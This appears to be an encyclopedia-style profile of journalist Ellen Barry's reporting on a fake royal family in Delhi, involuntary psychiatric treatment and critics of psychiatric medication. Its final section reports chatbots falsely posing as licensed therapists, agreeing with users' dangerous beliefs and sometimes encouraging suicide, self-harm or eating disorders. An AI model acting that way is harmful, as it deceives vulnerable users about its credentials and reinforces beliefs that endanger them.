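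Wilayat died in 1993. Her children said she had killed herself by swallowing crushed diamonds. Her daughter Sakina and son Ali Raza, also known as Cyrus, stayed on as recluses. Every few years they admitted a journalist, always a foreigner. In *Reclaiming the Lost House of Oudh*, Abhimanyu Kumar describes telephoning Cyrus for an interview and being told that a gentleman would not press further.

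Barry first got inside in 2016 and kept visiting for over a year. Cyrus talked about his sister as though she were alive, then called one night to admit that she had died seven months earlier and that he had buried her himself. He told Barry never to come back, but also said he was lonely. She waited a few days, then brought him a Filet-O-Fish from McDonald's.

Cyrus died in September 2017, and Barry set out to learn who he had been. His family's claim was already known to be doubtful. Anjum Qadar, an established descendant of the royal house, had rejected it as early as 1975, according to The Asian Age's *Story of Oudh's begum & prince comes to life*. But nobody had publicly established who the family really were. Barry followed the trail to Lucknow, the old capital of Oudh, and to Lahore in Pakistan. The decisive source was Shahid, a man in Bradford, England, who had been sending Cyrus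 money through Western Union.

Shahid said he was Cyrus's older brother. Cyrus's original name was Mickey Butt, and Princess Sakina's was Farhad. Their father, Inayatullah Butt, was the registrar of Lucknow University. After the 1947 Partition of British India into India and Pakistan, he moved the family to Lahore against Wilayat's wishes, and he died a few years later. By Shahid's account, Wilayat was furious at losing her property and slapped Pakistan's prime minister in public. Relatives in Lahore confirmed that she was then held in a mental hospital. She later took some of her children back to India, where she eventually declared herself queen of Oudh.

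In Barry's interpretation, an ordinary grievance that nobody addressed grew into an epic one, but she wrote that it was "impossible to know" whether Cyrus and Sakina realized that their story wasn't all true.

She put herself in this story too, partly out of necessity. She told Nieman Storyboard that Partition had destroyed many records and most people who knew the facts were dead, so writing in the first person helped her work around the gaps in the record. It also let her show how her relationship with Cyrus changed the investigation. After a long debate with her editor, she included the time he asked her to kiss him on the cheek because nobody had kissed him in ten years. Readers can see that she was fond of him and consider that when judging her conclusions.

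Writing in the first person also let Barry examine why foreign correspondents had wanted the story so badly for so long. Patel (2020) argues in *The Jungle Prince and the Western Gaze* that Western media built the myth and then debunked it. Barry partly agrees, and called her article "a story about how foreign correspondents do their job". Her access to the family depended on its refusal to talk to Indians.

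The 7,600-word article ran in November 2019 and was a Pulitzer finalist. The citation, in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Ben Taub of The New Yorker* (2020), credits Barry with finding "deeper truths rooted in the violence and trauma of the Partition of India".

Some Indian journalists doubted that all of this violence happened. The Asian Age's columnist praised Barry's persistence and criticized the Indian press for ignoring a nearby story, but offered to bet a "last rupee" that Hindus had not beaten Butt with hockey sticks in Lucknow in 1947. Kumar cites scholars who found that the city stayed peaceful. An assault could still have happened there, but their finding makes it less likely. The family lost its home whether or not the beating took place.

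Kumar's other objections vary in strength. He points out that Barry relied heavily on Shahid, who was dying, and that the article first calls him a half-brother and later a full brother. He also argues that the Shia and ancient Persian customs in Sakina's memoir show the family couldn't have been Kashmiri Sunnis named Butt. This is weak evidence, because people who had taken on the identity of a Shia dynasty would presumably have taken on its customs.

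Kumar has a better case about another brother, Asad. Barry and Raj reported in a follow-up article that the family had left Asad in Kashmir, where he died alone, but this may well be wrong. Sakina's memoir says he died in July 1980, while the family was living at the station. Md. Kasim, their servant from 1980 to 1993, told Kumar that he had traveled to Lucknow with Asad. Kasim was devoted to the family and could hardly verify its ancestry, but he would know whether he had met Asad.

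Kumar and Aletta André later wrote a book, *The House of Awadh* (2025). Open Magazine's *Mystery Begum* describes its conclusion as different from Barry's, but much of the difference is in interpretation. According to the Asian Review of Books article *The House of Awadh*, Kumar and André also report that Wilayat was married to a Kashmiri academic named Butt and was confined to an asylum in 1954 after she disrupted a speech by Pakistan's prime minister. That supports Barry's identification of the family. Kumar and André put more weight on Wilayat's politics, since she was president of the Jammu and Kashmir Muslim Conference at the time, and they treat the contradictions in her story as symptoms of trauma. They also take the claim of royal descent more seriously, though it is very hard to prove because it runs through the female line and a possibly temporary marriage.

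## Mental health reporting, from involuntary treatment to therapy chatbots

Barry returned to the United States in 2019. As New England bureau chief, she began traveling around a region where nearly every city seemed to have a homeless encampment. She told Aftab that mothers went around the camps looking for their children and that "usually they found other people's children." She thought this had become a crucial American story.

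Barry's chance to cover mental health full time came when Benedict Carey left the Times. In a farewell column that April, Carey (2021) described a "behavior beat" that had covered psychiatry, psychology, brain biology and social science, with articles on sports fandom and the mental benefits of binge drinking. In December, Ahmed (2021) reported that Barry was joining the health and science desk as its mental health reporter. She had wanted the job as soon as it opened. She thought the country had reached a turning point: the housing crisis had left many severely ill people homeless, people in their teens and twenties were describing their treatment on TikTok, and new ideas about trauma were competing with medical explanations.

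Barry says she looks for tension, especially where people's rights or interests conflict, and often picks a subject because she hasn't made up her mind about it. She researches the disputes within the field, then leaves most of that research out so that readers can focus on the people in the story. "My aim is not to persuade," she told Aftab. She wants to show the human stakes, set out different perspectives and let readers decide. This is difficult because a reporter's choice of whom to follow already sways readers somewhat.

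### "The Man in Room 117"

In January 2024 Barry published a story about Andrey Shevelyov, a 31-year-old in Vancouver, Washington, who preferred living in a tent to taking antipsychotic drugs. Doctors had diagnosed him with schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania, but he didn't accept the diagnosis. Nieman Storyboard's *Respecting the tortured voice and troubled choices of the mentally ill* reprints the story with her notes on how she reported it.

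After Shevelyov's release from jail, the county paid $8,400 to put him in a budget hotel for eight weeks. His mother, Olga Mintonye, hoped to persuade him to accept treatment before the money ran out. She and his stepfather, Sam, had concluded that only involuntary treatment, meaning psychiatric care without the patient's consent, could help him. They wanted it to be open-ended, with long-acting injections and intensive therapy.

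Barry had corresponded with the parents for almost two years and felt great sympathy for them. But they gave her about 500 pages of their son's medical records, which complicated their case. Like the court files she had used in Russia, the records let her follow what a system had done to one person over several years.

The law made the pattern likely. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not confine people who were not dangerous and could survive safely outside a hospital. A 1960 ruling barred courts from trying mentally incompetent defendants. A person facing serious charges could therefore be forcibly medicated until he was fit for trial, then go free and stop taking the drugs.

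Shevelyov went through versions of this repeatedly. Five days into his first involuntary hospital stay, he asked his doctor why they kept him "locked up like a rat". By the twelfth day he was willing to take Zyprexa, an antipsychotic, but told the doctor he would still rather be homeless. After a second stay, staff recorded "no change" and dropped him at a shelter. During a third, they strapped him to a bed by his waist, wrists and ankles. Two weeks of forced medication left him calmer, and he described his theories as his "active imagination". He went back to jail, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and was released.

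The parents could cite these records to show that medication sometimes calmed him, and opponents of force could cite them to show that the improvement never lasted. Kimberly Mosolf, of the nonprofit Disability Rights Washington, told Sam that another round would make his stepson more resistant. She cited figures from the Seattle area, where almost a quarter of people compelled to take medication had already been through it more than three times. These figures show that short periods of force often fail to end the cycle, but not that force made these patients worse, since the sickest people are probably the most likely to face it again. They are also weak evidence about the long-term treatment the parents wanted, which their son had never had.

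Mosolf favored "housing first", which gives people a permanent home without requiring treatment and lets outreach workers build trust slowly. Under this approach, Shevelyov got a one-bedroom apartment for $590 a month, which his disability check could cover. On moving day he was alert and funny. Within about a month he was screaming at night and losing weight. When Olga came to check on him during that time, he lunged at her and blocked the door. She promised Sam that she would not visit alone again.

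One month is too short to judge housing first, but the ending makes it hard to believe that an apartment was enough for this man. Barry reached a similar view. She told Aftab that the records had left her with no confidence in more "brief, sporadic involuntary treatment", and that there needed to be a third way that combined housing and treatment. She said she had no answer when she sat down to write.

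Barry withheld judgment on whether Shevelyov should be free to refuse treatment, but criticized the system around him. She called his cycle of confinement and release "nonsensical" in the article, and told Nieman Storyboard that the policy was incoherent and made people sicker. That judgment seems fair given the records, but she built the story partly to demonstrate it. She fought to keep the repetitive hospital material because she thought readers should have to suffer the monotony.

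She also deliberately chose an unusual case. Shevelyov had a supportive family, an education, a work history and no addiction, so she could examine involuntary treatment separately from problems such as addiction or a lack of family support. Many people in encampments have several such problems at once, and a reader can't tell from his story what would help them.

Her use of the records raises an ethical problem, which she discussed openly. His parents, who had power of attorney, shared them, and Barry did not ask his permission. He knew she had them because she questioned him about their contents, and he didn't seem disturbed. She reasoned that if the authorities considered him competent to refuse treatment and stand trial, he was competent to talk to a reporter. This is a good argument for interviewing him but a weaker one for publishing his records, because she could have asked a competent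 adult for permission. He wanted her to state clearly that he rejected the diagnosis and found his treatment inhumane, and she did.

He also believed that Barry's presence had helped him get services, including the apartment. If he was right, her reporting changed the outcome it described, much as her visits to Peepli Khera had changed how the neighbors behaved.

### "24, and Trying to Outrun Schizophrenia"

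The New York Times' *24, and Trying to Outrun Schizophrenia* opens with Kevin Lopez, a Syracuse University student, on his way to meet his girlfriend for Chinese food. He sees a falling leaf, or its shadow, and mistakes it for a running person. He gets into the car and focuses on things he knows are real, such as the vinyl of the seat. Lopez was in OnTrackNY, a program for people in the early stages of schizophrenia.

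Later in the story, he is alone in a basement room when he texts Barry that he is getting symptoms and asks her to "come and record". She sits with him while he paces, does push-ups against the wall and worries that he will be paralyzed if he falls asleep. He eats a sandwich and calms down, and after an hour he is sleeping deeply.

Barry tried to leave herself out of the first few drafts. She told Aftab that this would have hidden the fact that the man needed somebody with him and she was that person. She was right to include herself, because without her the scene would have shown him getting through an episode alone. But she had briefly taken on a role that his mother and others usually filled, and was no longer only watching.

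Barry viewed the program warmly, calling the story one of the most uplifting reporting experiences she had had and saying that Lopez clearly credited his care team with getting him through. Columbia Psychiatry's *OnTrackNY, an Early Intervention Program for Schizophrenia Overseen by Columbia Faculty* highlights program director Lisa Dixon's comment in the article that two years there might be enough to give people a great start. An account of one student who did well can show how such care works day to day, but trials are needed to tell whether it works for most patients.

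Barry told Aftab that arguments about mental illness focus too much on involuntary treatment, for and against, when regular attention from a social worker can make a real difference. She drew this lesson from OnTrackNY and from a street psychiatry team she followed in Los Angeles. Too often, she said, patients and their relatives have to coordinate care themselves, so even good care may fail.

### Laura Delano and the critics of psychiatry

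Barry's profile of Laura Delano, *Leading a Movement Away from Psychiatric Medication*, appeared in The New York Times on March 18, 2025, the day Delano published her memoir, *Unshrunk*. Delano took 19 psychiatric drugs between the ages of 13 and 27. She now coaches people who want to stop taking such drugs, and runs a nonprofit, Inner Compass Initiative, with her husband, Cooper Davis. The profile begins with one client, a lawyer who is reducing his lithium and has had a terrible night. He wonders whether the cause is the lower dose, his taco seasoning or a relapse, and whether the doctors are right after all.

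His uncertainty is the main medical problem with quitting, because withdrawal and relapse can look alike. Medical Brief's *Move to quit psychiatric medication gains momentum*, a long adaptation of the profile, presents both sides. Mark Horowitz, a psychiatrist, used advice from an online peer group to come off an antidepressant because his training had not taught him how. Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke, said that Delano's path made sense for millions of overtreated people but not for those with chronic illness who risked homelessness or hospitalization without medication. Jonathan Alpert of the American Psychiatric Association called Inner Compass's materials "biased" and "frightening".

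The most detailed objections came from the journalist Robert Whitaker. His book *Anatomy of an Epidemic* had convinced Delano that treatment was causing her suffering, and she later worked for his website, Mad in America. Barry wrote that reviewers in scientific journals had dismissed the book as polemical and accused it of cherry-picking data. When Whitaker asked for her sources, she gave him three book reviews, all by psychiatrists in psychiatric journals. He argued that her wording implied a scientific consensus from peer-reviewed research, and that she had ignored favorable reviews and an award from Investigative Reporters and Editors. He asked for a retraction, but Hilary Stout, an editor on the desk, replied that the paper stood by its language.

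Barry's sentence was accurate but incomplete. Psychiatrists are well placed to judge a book about psychiatric drugs, but this book attacked their profession, and readers should have been able to take that into account. One of the journals is the official publication of the American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology, whose president Barry also quoted in the article. Adding "psychiatrists" to the sentence would have answered most of the complaint.

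Whitaker's criticism is stronger on antipsychotics. The profile says that Inner Compass cites studies in which people on these drugs do worse than people who never take them or who stop, and calls this misleading because only people with severe symptoms take them. That objection is sound for studies that simply compare the two groups, but Whitaker points out that the first study Barry linked to was a randomized trial. The Dutch researcher Lex Wunderink had assigned patients who had stabilized after a first psychotic episode either to stay on medication or to taper. Seven years later, 40 percent of the tapering group had recovered, compared with 18 percent of the other group. Random assignment is meant to prevent the imbalance Barry described, so her objection is not enough to dismiss this trial. The result still applies only to patients like those in the trial, and doesn't show that stopping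 is safe for someone with long-standing schizophrenia.

His third objection is weaker. Barry wrote that, according to critics, a study linking antidepressants to violence had distorted its findings. Whitaker replies that the study was a review of 130 randomized trials, and that the criticism came from the Science Media Centre, which gets some of its funding from drug companies. The funding is a reason to read the criticism carefully, but he doesn't respond to the criticism itself.

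Whitaker also questions the article's statement that medication is the only evidence-based treatment for severe mental illness. That statement fits poorly with Barry's own reporting on OnTrackNY, whose coordinated care impressed her.

Bruce Levine (2025), a critic of psychiatry who knows Delano personally, is much angrier. In *Unshrunk*, he accuses Barry of marginalizing Delano to protect the psychiatric establishment. He says the profile warns against quitting medication without clinical supervision but omits how badly Delano's own clinicians had handled her withdrawal. One halved her dose of a tranquilizer at once and allowed four weeks for coming off lithium. He is right about the missing details, but the profile does say that she had a "brutal withdrawal" under a psychopharmacologist's guidance, and that doctors had once dismissed severe withdrawal as practically impossible.

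Levine objects to two other passages about Delano. Barry reported that Delano says she is not "anti-psychiatry" but left out Delano's reason, that she finds it counterproductive to define herself against anything. Barry also wrote that former patients had lacked an aspirational model before Delano. Levine is probably right that Judi Chamberlin was one. Her book on patient-run alternatives came out in 1978, and Delano calls her a hero.

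He also sees guilt by association in Barry's mention of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had suggested that antidepressants contributed to school shootings. But a profile of the movement needed to mention Kennedy, because he had just announced a federal inquiry into the drugs and Davis had praised him for understanding how serious withdrawal could be.

Barry's comments about psychiatry's critics are milder than either man's account of her suggests. She told Aftab it would be a mistake to dismiss all their arguments as part of a culture war. She said that many Americans in their thirties and forties have taken psychiatric drugs since childhood, and that it is reasonable to ask how this works out over the long term. One can ask this, she said, without accepting "the whole bundle of arguments", and she called Kennedy's claim about school shootings false. Much of the mail she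 got about the profile was angry, which she took as a sign that nobody was addressing the question adequately.

### Chatbots posing as therapists

A month before her profile of Delano, who tells people that she is not a doctor, Barry wrote about chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists. Her February 2025 article, reprinted in part by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders*, reports that the American Psychological Association, the largest US association of psychologists, gave a warning to a panel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

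The association's chief executive, Arthur C. Evans Jr., cited two lawsuits against Character.AI, an app where users create and talk to fictional characters. In Florida, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after exchanges with a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. In Texas, a 17-year-old with autism became hostile and violent toward his parents while he was corresponding with a supposed psychologist. Both families allege that the company is to blame, but the order of events alone can't establish that a chatbot caused either boy's behavior.

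Evans was mainly concerned that the chatbots encouraged users' beliefs instead of challenging them, even when the beliefs became dangerous. He said a human therapist who gave the same answers could lose their license or face legal action. The danger is real, although his association has an interest in the outcome because it represents people whose work such programs might replace.

Barry attributes the growing problem to a change in how chatbots produce their replies. Early therapy programs such as Woebot and Wysa followed rules and scripts written by mental health professionals. They often led users through the exercises of cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Generative chatbots use an AI model to compose new replies, so nobody has checked a given answer in advance. Barry writes that these chatbots build strong emotional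 bonds with users, often by mirroring and amplifying what they believe. Scripted programs are safer in this respect, but they respond poorly to anything their writers didn't foresee.

Her distinction is useful, but she groups ChatGPT with Replika and Character.AI as platforms designed for entertainment. That description fits the two companion apps much better than it fits ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant.

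The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) carries more of the article, including research on conversations users posted to a Reddit community. Some screenshots showed chatbots encouraging suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Because people choose what to post, the screenshots are evidence that chatbots give such replies, but they don't measure how often. The psychologists' association asked the FTC for an investigation, which could force companies to hand over internal data. An FTC spokesperson declined to comment.

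The association objected to both deception and excessive agreement. In a letter to the FTC quoted by Futurism, it argued that chatbots posing as qualified professionals fall under the agency's duty to prevent deception. A clear label might fix that problem. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI 'therapists'*, Character.AI told Barry that characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors now carry a warning not to rely on them for professional advice. But a label does not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user's dangerous ideas. Almost a year later, Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026) tested five of the app's most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters and still found weak safeguards and excessive agreement.

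State laws have the same limitation, because a ban on claiming to provide treatment can change how a company advertises without changing what its program tells users. Fortune (2025) reported that Illinois and Nevada had banned products that claim to provide mental health treatment, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. The makers of Earkick, a chatbot in the form of a cartoon panda, had started calling it a therapist after users did so in reviews, because the word helped people find the app, but they later dropped the term.

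Carroll (2026), in *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*, quotes the psychologists' association's November 2025 guidance that chatbots may be suitable as a supplement to continuing work with a therapist, but not as a substitute. Carroll also describes a 2026 Times investigation by Barry's colleagues Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill, in which therapists reported patients whose delusions followed conversations with chatbots.

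The warnings in Barry's article come from Evans and his association, and she did not endorse them in her interviews with Aftab and Nieman Storyboard. She brought up AI with Nieman Storyboard to say that it made transcribing her recordings much easier.
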